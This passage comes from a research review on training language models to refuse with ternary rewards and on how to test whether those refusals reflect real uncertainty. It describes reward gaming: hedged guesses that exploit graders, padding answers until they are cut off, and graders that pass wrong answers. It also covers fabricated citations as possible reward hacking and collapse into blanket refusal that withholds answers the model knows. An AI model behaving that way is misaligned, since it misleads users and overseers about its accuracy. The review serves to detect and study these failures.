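By the end of this single run, responses filled the 256-token limit, so the final answer line may have been cut off. If a ternary reward gave 0 for missing answers, a model could avoid the penalty on hard questions by writing until it ran out of space. This is a conjecture, since Sahoo and Shenk did not train on such a reward. A developer can prevent it by scoring missing answers below refusals, but this also penalises honest attempts that run out of room. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest asking for the answer first, though the model then cannot reason in writing before it answers.

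### Hedged guesses

Published grading instructions differ on how to grade a reply such as "I'm not certain, but perhaps 1934". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its grader to count even a random guess as an attempt. *Cortex* (2026) includes uncertainty and insufficiently specific answers in its "not attempted" grade. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) accepts an answer as correct despite hedging or guessing if it includes the full reference answer and nothing false.

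These choices matter a lot if the same grader supplies a training reward. The table uses λ = 3 and a guess with a 30% chance of being right. A plain refusal earns 0.

| How the grader treats a hedged guess | If right | If wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always as an attempt | +1 | −3 | −1.8 |
| Always as a refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As right if it matches, otherwise as a refusal | +1 | 0 | +0.3 |

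In the second row, the model can add invented dates to its refusals without being penalized. The third row is worse because it restores binary grading for any value of λ.

An inconsistent grader could produce the third row by accident. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) graded each response ten times and found recurring patterns that the grader judged inconsistently, including on whether a response was an attempt. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that decisions about whether a response gave an answer were much more stable than verdicts of "cannot judge", so inconsistency about attempts may be limited to awkward wordings. But training can make those wordings more common if they earn more reward.

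A model might learn this under a ternary reward, but that is again a conjecture. If it did, its refusals would grow longer and contain names and dates, and its accuracy on attempted questions would improve. That accuracy measure can therefore mislead, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) notes that it encourages hedging. GPT-5 left 13.3% of the questions there unattempted and got 64.3% of the rest right, or about 56% of all questions.

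Hedges are also an unreliable warning to readers that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but three quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge.

As a countermeasure, the grader can first record whether the response commits to an answer, then compare that answer with the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* has its grader fill in a form like this, and a fixed table converts the entries into a score. The grader also needs a factual note for each question, but the note does not depend on the response, so a developer could reuse it for a whole GRPO group. However, scoring every hedged guess as an attempt removes any incentive to write "probably 1934" unless hedged answers have their own reward tier.

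### Avoiding work, and the side effects of length penalties

A model might refuse a problem that it could solve with a long attempt. The ternary reward alone does not favour this. If a long attempt has an 80% chance of success, it earns +0.6 on average at λ = 1, compared with 0 for a refusal. A length penalty of more than 0.6 on the attempt would make refusal score higher.

The collapse of Zhang and colleagues' search agents and the puzzle refusals that cited time or effort both fit this pattern, but neither result shows that saving effort was the cause. A developer who suspects this can check whether response length and coverage fall together on problems that the starting model could solve.

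The direct countermeasure is a penalty for false refusals. Suppose a refusal loses φ points whenever another response in the group solves the problem. On a problem that some other response solves, answering has the higher expected reward when

$$q > \frac{\lambda - \varphi}{1 + \lambda}$$

At λ = 3, a φ of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5, so the model will give more wrong answers to questions it only half knows. Lucky guesses can also make a question look solvable. If a question has four options, seven random guesses will include a right one 87% of the time.

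Length penalties can also affect confidence. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a learned reward for general response quality. They then added a penalty for each token. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one, averaged over four runs each:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
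| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |

The model became more overconfident, mainly because its accuracy fell while its stated confidence did not. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes hedges and that reward models already give lower scores to correct answers that are hedged, but they did not test this directly or measure refusals.

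Under a ternary reward, a length penalty could push a model to abstain more, because "I don't know" is usually the shortest response. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with a length penalty became over-cautious and refused too often, though the only evidence reported was examples. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring traits that the penalty does not target, such as confidence and hedging, on the trained model's own responses. This requires an extra evaluation run each time the reward changes.

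### Graders that accept wrong answers

If a wrong answer passes the grader with probability a, its average reward is a − λ(1 − a). The effective penalty is therefore

$$\lambda - a(1 + \lambda)$$

At λ = 1, a grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers reduces the average penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 0.6. The average penalty falls to zero when a, the fraction of wrong answers accepted, reaches λ/(1+λ), the same value as the answer threshold. This fraction can also rise during training, because training reinforces the wrong answers that pass. When this happens, reward rises but hand-checked accuracy does not.

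*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models with language-model judges that had no reference answers. In one set of runs, a refusal earned 0.85 and the judge kept its default strictness. The model refused 17% of questions and got 33% wrong. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, the model should have answered only when it was at least 85% likely to be right, yet only about 60% of the answers it gave were right. A judge that passed many wrong answers would explain this. Making the judge stricter raised refusals to 63% of questions and cut wrong answers to 4%, but it also reduced right answers from 50% to 33%.

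A second grader can catch errors that the first misses. *VerIF* (2025), which trained models to follow instructions, got better results from program checks and a language-model judge together than from either alone. With the judge alone, the reward rose faster, possibly because the judge was easier to exploit. A second grader requires more computation to grade each response, and it helps only where its mistakes differ from the first one's.

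Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based on the grader's record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing right answers. They therefore audit some accepted responses for correctness and use the results to steer training. In their language-model experiment, the grader's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the fall. The method needs reliable labels for responses that the grader has already passed, and new labels if the model learns new ways to pass.

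## Which tests separate a real change of preference from exploitation of the reward?

No single test is enough. The strongest evidence comes from comparing the model's refusals with random refusals at the same coverage, making it answer the questions it refused, and repeating both checks on look-alike questions and new subjects. A higher reward or fewer wrong answers cannot show that the model's preference has changed, because a model can achieve both by refusing questions regardless of whether it could answer them correctly.

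### Why the reward and the error rate are not enough

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The model has a 90% chance of being right on 500 of them and a 10% chance on the other 500. With λ = 2, it should answer only when its chance is above 67%. The table gives the expected results of five ways of behaving:

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
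| Answers everything | 500 | 500 | 0 | −500 | 50% |
| Refuses 420 questions at random | 290 | 290 | 420 | −290 | 50% |
| Refuses 400 hard and 20 easy questions | 442 | 138 | 420 | +166 | 76% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – |
| Learns more facts and answers everything | 722 | 278 | 0 | +166 | 72% |

Refusing questions at random raises the score by 210 points and removes 42% of the wrong answers. Refusing every question improves both measures even more. The search agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with a small fixed refusal reward refused 99.9% of questions, so it got only 0.1% wrong.

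Models with the same score can also have learned different things. The third and fifth models both earn +166, but the fifth has learned nothing about when to refuse.

The following tests look for differences that the score conceals:

| Test | If the preference has shifted | If the model is gaming the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy at equal coverage | Answers are right more often than under random refusal | Answers are about as accurate as under random refusal |
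| Make the model answer what it refused | Those answers are mostly wrong | Those answers are right about as often as the others |
| Compare the probabilities of refusing and inventing | Refusing gains only on questions the model cannot answer | Refusing gains on all questions |
| Change the reward values | Refusals persist on hopeless questions and shift on half-known ones | Refusals depend on the stated reward, even on hopeless questions |
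| Use look-alike questions | Refusals follow what the model can answer | Refusals follow names, topics or style |
| Change the wording and the grader | Results hardly change | Refusals or measured accuracy fall |
| Try new subjects | The model still refuses selectively | The model guesses again or refuses everything |
| Repeat the training | Runs give similar results | Some runs may find an exploit that others miss |

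### Accuracy at equal coverage

The simplest version of this test randomly deletes as many of the starting model's answers as the trained model refused to give. On average, this leaves accuracy on the remaining answers unchanged, at 50% in the example, compared with 76% for the selective model. The 50% figure varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 questions and about 4.3 points on 100, so small tests can miss modest improvements.

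Random refusal is a weak baseline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger one in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They let the starting model answer every question, scored its confidence in each answer, and withheld the least confident answers until coverage matched that of the trained model.

At equal coverage, a trained model can have a lower error rate for only two reasons: it gives better answers, or it withholds more of the wrong ones. If $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate and $c$ is coverage, the error rate among the answers given is

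$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of refused questions that the starting model had answered wrongly. In the example, $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 86% for the selective model and 50% for the random one.

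Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this test to Wei and colleagues' ternary reward, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, the starting model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions that the trained model refused. When the starting model's answers were instead withheld according to their token probabilities, only 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. When they were withheld according to semantic entropy, 84.6% were wrong. The semantic entropy method draws ten extra answers, groups them by meaning and treats widely scattered answers as a sign of doubt.

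The trained models therefore roughly matched a good external filter at choosing what to refuse. Their remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1%. Their preferences may still have shifted, since they now refuse without a filter, but ordinary learning explains much of the fall in errors.

For a fairer comparison, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained each starting model for accuracy alone and then applied the filter. The table gives average error rates among the answers, with coverage matched within each row. R-Tuning is the supervised method, and UCPO is the method that compares answers and refusals separately.

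| Method that trains refusals | Its own error rate | Starting model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% |

The model trained with the ternary reward and the accuracy-trained model with a filter performed almost equally well. R-Tuning and UCPO gave fewer wrong answers but did worse than filtering the starting model, so the reduction in wrong answers did not reflect better judgement.

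A crude rule can still pass this test. For example, a model that refuses every question about a person with a rare name does better than random refusal if it would usually get those questions wrong.

### Making the model answer

A developer can ask the questions the model refused again, with a prompt that rules out refusing. In the example, the model that refused at random would get 50% of them right, the same as on the questions it answered. The selective model would get 14% right, compared with 76% on the questions it answered.

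Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, ran this test on a search system in which one part gathers documents and the other either answers from them or refuses because they are inadequate. When they made the Qwen3-8B version answer the questions it had refused, it got about 11% right, compared with 54% on the questions it had chosen to answer.

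The model's refusals were clearly informative, but more about the documents than about its memory. During training, a refusal earned a reward only when the search had failed. A program judged this mainly by checking whether the documents contained the reference answer. Park and colleagues also added irrelevant documents to some successful searches, so that the model would not learn to refuse whenever it saw irrelevant material.

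Forcing a model to answer can also reveal that it is refusing questions it can answer correctly. Che and colleagues found that their collapsed model was still right 94–97% of the time when they forced it to answer. They used a control run to trace its refusals to the penalty.

An average can hide needless refusals. The selective model's 14% includes 20 questions on which it is right 90% of the time. To find them, a developer has to force several answers to each question and check the accuracy on each question separately. On multiple-choice tests, the comparison also has to account for guessing, since a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time.

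A model can have low forced accuracy even if it knew the answers before training. Training may have damaged its answers, or the new prompt may produce careless ones. Asking the starting model the same questions helps check this. If the starting model gets 60% right and the trained model gets 14%, the refusals match the trained model's ability, but training has reduced that ability.

### Refusing and inventing on the same prompt

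Counting refusals does not show how strongly a model favours them. Suppose a system always gives the model's most probable response, and the only choices are a refusal and one invented date. Training that raises the probability of refusing from 45% to 55% switches the response from the date to a refusal, while a larger rise, from 5% to 40%, leaves the response unchanged.

A developer can instead draw 100 responses to each question before and after training, and count right answers, refusals and inventions. Here is a made-up example:

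| Question and model | Right | Refused | Invented or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question, before training | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Known question, after a preference shift | 84 | 3 | 13 |
| Known question, after learning to refuse everything | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Unknown question, before training | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Unknown question, after either kind of training | 0 | 90 | 10 |

The model's odds of refusing the unknown question rather than inventing an answer go from 19 to 1 against to 9 to 1 in favour whichever lesson it has learned, so only its response to the known question can distinguish the two lessons.

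Measuring only the probability of the exact words "I don't know" saves work but can mislead, because a model has many ways to refuse. Suppose a model refuses with five phrases, each 4% of the time, and training makes it use just one of them, 20% of the time. That phrase becomes five times as common, but the refusal rate is still 20%. Che and colleagues avoided this problem by making the first token determine whether the model answers or refuses, which isn't possible in ordinary conversation.

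This comparison measures how much a model's behaviour changes, but not why. A model that refuses because it sees an unfamiliar name will show the same rise in refusals as one that refuses because it doesn't know the answer.

### Changing the reward values

When the penalty changes, a model that follows the threshold should still refuse questions that have no right answer and change its behaviour only on questions it partly knows how to answer.

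Mohamadi and colleagues told frontier models the points for each outcome and asked for the answer that maximises the expected reward. A developer can use their prompts as a template. To test for a lasting preference, the developer can also ask the same questions without mentioning points or refusals.

If the refusals disappear when the prompt omits the scoring rule, the model has probably learned to follow stated rules and would still invent answers in ordinary conversation. Whether that is a fault depends on the developer's aim. He and colleagues deliberately trained their model to follow the target in the prompt, and a developer who wants the same behavior should expect refusals to change with the prompt.

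The effects of changing the rewards during training are harder to interpret. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained separate models with refusal rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which imply confidence thresholds for answering of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. On PopQA, the share answered by the Qwen2.5 model rose slightly as the refusal reward increased, from 19.5% to 19.7% to 23.2%.

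In a wider set of runs with that model, coverage stayed almost complete when the reward for refusing was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Coverage dropped abruptly when that reward was raised to −0.9, and further increases made little consistent difference.

If the training code kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, that would explain this pattern, because the division cancels the size of the penalty in groups with only refusals and wrong answers. Each group had only five responses, so few groups would have contained right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, saw refusals on CRAG more than double over the same three reward values. If a model's behavior doesn't change with the size of the reward, the cause may therefore be a limitation of the training algorithm rather than an exploit.

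### Look-alike questions

The best check for crude cues is a pair of questions that differ only in whether the model can answer them. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each in two versions. One version offers the right answer, three wrong answers and an option to refuse, so refusing is a mistake. The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so refusing is the only correct choice.

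Eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models answered each question three times with the correct answer among the options and three times without it, giving 9,312 responses. The useful measure is the difference in refusal rates between the two versions. If a model refuses 40% of both, its refusals do not depend on whether the answer is there. Topic and wording cannot explain any difference because they are the same in both versions. The test does not cover recall, since a model can detect that the answer is missing by checking the options.

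Testing recall takes questions about both famous and obscure subjects, which the developer sorts by whether the starting model can answer them. The table compares a preference shift with the rule "refuse if the name is unfamiliar":

| Question | Preference shift | Unfamiliar-name rule |
|---|---|---|
| Famous person, fact the model knows | Answers | Answers |
| Famous person, fact the model does not know | Refuses | Invents |
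| Obscure person, fact the model knows | Answers | Refuses |
| Obscure person, fact the model does not know | Refuses | Refuses |
| Invented person | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the second and third rows separate the two explanations. A test that uses only famous and invented people can't distinguish them, even if the model scores perfectly. Sorting the questions into groups requires many sampled answers per question, and the groups may still differ in some cue that the developer hasn't thought of.

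### A study of invented citations

Models also invent references, and readers cannot tell unless they look them up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) investigated whether models do this because they cannot recall a real source or because training has rewarded them for citing. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. Each subject had 100 questions about well-known works, 100 about obscure but real works with 2–49 citations, and 100 that no real work could answer. For the last group, Naboulsi searched databases and rejected any candidate if the search found a matching title or a very similar paper.

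The obscure works were meant to show whether a model fabricates because it lacks knowledge or because training rewarded it for fabricating. A model that merely lacks knowledge should fail in much the same way on obscure and unanswerable questions, since it can recall a source for neither. Naboulsi expected a model rewarded for fabricating to treat the two kinds of question differently, and predicted that fabrication would rise most on the obscure works. A weakness in this reasoning is that the honest reply is "I don't know" both for an obscure paper the model cannot recall and for a paper that does not exist.

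Naboulsi compared three open base models and three later training stages of each, twelve models in all. Each model answered every question under four prompts: a neutral one, one asking for at least two citations, one stating that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources. This gave 43,200 responses and four kinds of evidence.

**Training stage.** On the obscure works, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known works, so the predicted extra rise on obscure works did not appear. Most of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate example responses, before any optimisation for preferences or rewards. The base models also rarely cited anything, with citations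 in only 5% of one base model's responses, compared with 76% for its final version.

The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi added three more models, which raised this to 83%, and again found no extra rise on obscure works, with the estimate now slightly in the opposite direction.

Asking for citations in the prompt raised fabrication in the trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to about 45%, so length explains only part of the effect. In the three original base models, fabrication fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because they stopped citing. In a base model added later, it rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

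These changes happened with the model's parameters fixed, so they show that asking for sources can lead a model to fabricate them. They are consistent with reward hacking but also with ordinary obedience, since a model that supplies sources on request without being able to check them will invent some. When the prompt gave permission to be uncertain, 32% of responses across all twelve models contained a citation, compared with 68% for the neutral prompt.

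Naboulsi trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. On material like its training data, the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 95% of the time. On citations generated by an 8-billion-parameter model, it ranked a real citation above a fabricated one only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

A second probe, trained on the citations themselves, scored 89% on citations from other questions. A measure of question difficulty scored only 52%, so difficulty does not seem to explain the result. Something inside the model therefore differs between real and fabricated citations, though Naboulsi does not claim that the model knows which are fake. The probes read a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model because the planned 70-billion-parameter one was too large for the available hardware.

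A small preference model given only surface features, such as the number and format of citations, chose a trained model's response over a base model's 86% of the time. When both responses had the same number of citations, the rate fell to 52%. A grader that counts sources without checking them would therefore favour the trained models, but the study has no evidence that any developer used such a grader.

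Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Comparing the training stages cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the stages differ in much more than their rewards. A better test would give the same questions to two copies of one model, one trained with a binary reward and the other with a ternary reward.

### Changing the wording and the grader

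Changing the grader should expose a model that has learned a phrase the training grader happens to accept. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to give rewards and a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to grade the test. Developers can also ask the model to refuse in other words, such as "no answer", or remove the suggestion to refuse from the prompt. A real preference should persist through these changes, though a small drop may only mean that the new instructions are harder for the model to follow.

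Two graders can make the same mistakes, so people also need to read some of the responses, and their sample must contain enough of the errors in question. In a first check, the grading system in the citation study agreed with Naboulsi's own labels on 96% of 50 citations. But 88% of those citations were real, so a grader that called everything real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the weighted scores were 72% for the system and 55% for a grader that called everything real.

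That grading system, which relied on a language model with web search, also changed during the study. At first it classified 37% of the citations it examined as fabricated. Partway through, this rose to 49%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed, and it stayed there even after the model's searching had returned to normal. Naboulsi had 500 of the citations graded again and found no clear sign that the errors favoured one prompt over another, but the sample was too small to rule this out.

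A developer who grades the starting model in one month and the trained model in the next could mistake a drift in grading for an effect of training. Mixing both sets of responses and grading them together avoids this.

### New subjects

The blogger pranavc28 tested whether training transfers between subjects in an informal study of fact-checking. The model, gpt-oss-20b, judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was not enough to decide, and stated its confidence. The blogger used GRPO to train one version on 1,000 claims from FEVER, which draws on Wikipedia, and another on 340 claims from each of FEVER, VitaminC (edits to Wikipedia) and ClimateFEVER (climate science).

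The reward had seven parts. A correct label earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1, with a further loss of 2 for answering "not enough information" when evidence existed. Five smaller terms scored the probability of the right label, the accuracy of the stated confidence, how well that confidence matched the model's own probabilities, whether the label was consistent with those probabilities, and format.

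The last column shows the change in recall, the share of undecidable claims that the model correctly labelled "not enough information". Each test had 1,000 new claims.

| Training data | Test set | Accuracy before and after | Change in recall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | FEVER | 66.0% → 72.4% | +14.9 |
| | VitaminC | 70.6% → 69.6% | −0.6 |
| | ClimateFEVER | 60.3% → 59.1% | −0.2 |
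| All three | FEVER | 66.0% → 79.7% | +29.3 |
| | VitaminC | 70.6% → 69.5% | −1.5 |
| | ClimateFEVER | 60.3% → 59.1% | +0.2 |

The two gains on FEVER were the only statistically significant changes in recall. pranavc28 concludes that this kind of self-awareness does not carry over to new subjects.

Only the first version tests that claim, because the second trained on all three datasets. The second still did not improve on VitaminC and ClimateFEVER, which suggests that the training did not work on them at all, so the first version may not have failed because of transfer either. Even on FEVER, the models' confidence did not come to indicate which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the two trained versions were more confident in the right one only 48% and 43% of the time. They may have learned how FEVER labels its claims without learning to recognise their own errors.

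*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) gives better evidence that refusals can transfer. It trained models to answer and then write "sure" or "unsure", and counted "unsure" as a refusal. For each question, GRPO sampled ten responses, whose answers were grouped by meaning. A response marked "sure" earned a reward if at least half of the answers agreed with its own, and one marked "unsure" earned a reward if fewer did. Correct answers earned a separate reward.

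The FISCORE experiments used only Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, for training and three other sets for testing. Their reliability score runs from 0 to 100 and combines two F1 scores, one for answering questions the starting model got right and one for refusing those it got wrong.

| Model and method | Pararel (training set) | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
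| Llama 8B, R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B, FISCORE | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen 7B, R-Tuning | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 7B, FISCORE | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

R-Tuning looked better on the training subject and much worse elsewhere. Refusing half of the TriviaQA questions at random would have given the Llama model a score of about 46. R-Tuning's 49.5 is barely better than that, while FISCORE's 70.8 is far above it. The combined score is essential because a Llama model that refused every NaturalQuestions question would get 77 on the refusal half, higher than FISCORE's 72.5, but zero on the answering half.

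The transfer came with a drop in the Llama model's accuracy, from 68.4% to 61.7% on TriviaQA and from 37.1% to 21.7% on NaturalQuestions. FISCORE also needed the accuracy reward. Without it, the Qwen model marked almost everything "unsure", because scattered wrong answers with that label earned the full confidence reward.

These results agree with those of Wei and colleagues, whose models also refused selectively on question sets they had not trained on. Together they outweigh the fact-checking study, though they mostly cover short factual questions. Transferring from one trivia set to another is easier than transferring to long answers or open conversation. A crude cue can also transfer, since a model can refuse questions that contain unfamiliar names in any subject.

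### Repeating the training

Many comparisons in this field rest on one training run per method, and the statistical tests often do not measure how much results vary between runs. pranavc28 resampled the test results 10,000 times, which shows how much the choice of test claims matters but not how much a second training run would differ. Asking one model the same question three times has the same limitation. The late recovery that Che and colleagues saw in a 7-billion-parameter model also comes from a single run.

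A developer with several runs can also check whether they refuse the same questions. In the 1,000-question example, two runs that each refused 420 questions at random would share about 42% of their refusals. Two runs that each refused 400 hard and 20 easy questions would share about 76%, even if each chose at random within the two groups. High agreement rules out random refusal, but the runs could all have learned the same crude cue from shared training data.

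## Do the model's internal states show that it refuses because it does not know?

A model's internal states are only partial evidence that it refuses because it does not know. They often differ between questions it can answer and questions it cannot, especially when it does not recognise a name or when the question has no valid answer. They differ much less when the model bases a wrong answer on something it has learned. Even a clear difference may not cause the refusal. No published study appears to have compared a model's internal states before and after training with refusal rewards.

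### What a linear probe can establish

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers while leaving the model unchanged. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

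Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ is the S-shaped function from the refusal gate described earlier. The label might be "the model will refuse" or "the answer will be right". If the probe predicts the label on new questions, the activations contain information about the label.

That information may come from the wording of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested this with 784 factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B identified the later events with 98.2% accuracy, but a classifier given only the text reached 95.2%, largely because most of these questions name a year. In predicting whether the answer would be right, the probe beat the best text-only classifier by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. In predicting whether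 the model would refuse or answer wrongly, the difference was 7.4 points, so the activations did contain information about the coming refusal that the classifier did not get from the text.

But recent dates seem to have triggered those refusals, more than ignorance in general. All 147 were on questions about later events. The model refused none of the 153 obscure older questions, even though it got 102 of them wrong.

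Researchers can test for a cause by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations and checking whether the response changes. When they steered Qwen strongly towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, every response began with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations gave about the same result. Steering strongly away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of right answers intact. The direction therefore controls how a response begins, but the experiment does not show why the model begins with a refusal opening without steering.

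### Hallucinations built on real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, regardless of whether the answer is true. For example, a model that wrongly says Barack Obama was born in Chicago may be drawing on a real association between Obama and the city, but it has no such association when it gives Portland as the birthplace of someone it knows nothing about.

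Llama-3-8B completed 12,293 factual statements and got 3,506 right. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. There were 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

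The model's internal states for associated hallucinations were much like those for right answers, while those for unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster. A probe at the end of the prompt distinguished right answers from unassociated hallucinations 93% of the time, but from associated ones only 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. The sorting method guarantees some of the similarity, since it selects errors that depend heavily on the name. But the similarity also appeared in measurements that the sorting did not use, such as the strength of the activations at the name.

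Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to refuse. One version learned from 1,000 unassociated hallucinations paired with refusals, and another from 1,000 associated ones. Both also trained on 1,000 right answers, which they were meant to keep. The tests used 200 new samples of each type:

| Type of hallucination in training | Unassociated hallucinations refused | Associated hallucinations refused |
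|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The version trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 28% of the questions the model had originally answered with associated hallucinations, and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. The 28% refusal rate is therefore not evidence that this version had learned to detect associated hallucinations.

The same limit applies to reward bands, which can make refusals selective only if the model represents some difference between questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong. For the most popular subjects in this experiment, 52% of answers were right, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones. Suppose training taught the model to refuse all the unassociated cases, but it could not tell the other two groups apart. Its remaining answers would be right 52 times out of 66,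 or 79% of the time. No value of λ would then remove only the errors, because the model would get the most reward by answering all 66 questions if λ were below about 3.7, and by refusing all 66 if λ were higher.

Real training may do somewhat better. The probe's 69% is above chance, and reinforcement learning can strengthen a weak signal or teach the model the missing fact. A model that reasons before answering also produces new activations that a probe on the prompt cannot measure. Cheang and colleagues studied short completions and supervised fine-tuning, so they tested neither possibility.

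### Circuits for known and unknown names

Unassociated hallucinations may be easier to detect because models have an internal signal for unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. Steering the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

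The autoencoder was trained on the base model, but its directions also affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training reused an existing mechanism. A refusal reward could plausibly do the same, which would require much less learning than building a new mechanism for detecting gaps in the model's knowledge.

The mechanism differs between models. Kazei cites work by Lindsey and colleagues which found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default and that features for recognised names suppress the refusal. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B instead attempts an answer by default, and that no single feature marks the wrong answers.

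A signal for unfamiliar names is also only a rough guide to what a model knows. A reward that strengthened only this signal would teach the model the unfamiliar-name rule from the previous section. So even if the signal is active when the model refuses, the model may still know the answer.

### Probes that partly detect refusals

A probe for right answers can also succeed by detecting refusals, because researchers often label both refusals and wrong answers "not right". A probe that detected only an upcoming refusal would then seem to detect missing knowledge.

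Kazei tested whether the probe for right answers was mainly detecting refusals in Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 62.9% of questions from PopQA. On that dataset, the probe beat the best text-only classifier by 24.9 percentage points. After Kazei removed the refusals and retrained the probe, the margin was still 20.8 points. On TriviaQA, the same change reduced the margin from 21.3 to 17.7 points. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from separating right answers from wrong ones.

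On the same test, the margin on PopQA was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so model size does not seem to explain Llama's stronger signal. Llama's probe also worked on other question sets without retraining, keeping 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Google's Gemma 2 2B kept none of their advantage.

Kazei's proposed explanation is that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training. If this explanation is correct, refusal training may strengthen a model's internal signal that its answer is right. But the model families differ in many other ways, and the study covers only models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and used the smallest of them to grade the answers.

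### Signals that do not stop the answer

A model can detect that a question has no answer and still answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of each response, it compared the model's score for its most likely answering word with its score for its most likely refusing word. The difference separated the two kinds of question well above chance, but the answering word still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

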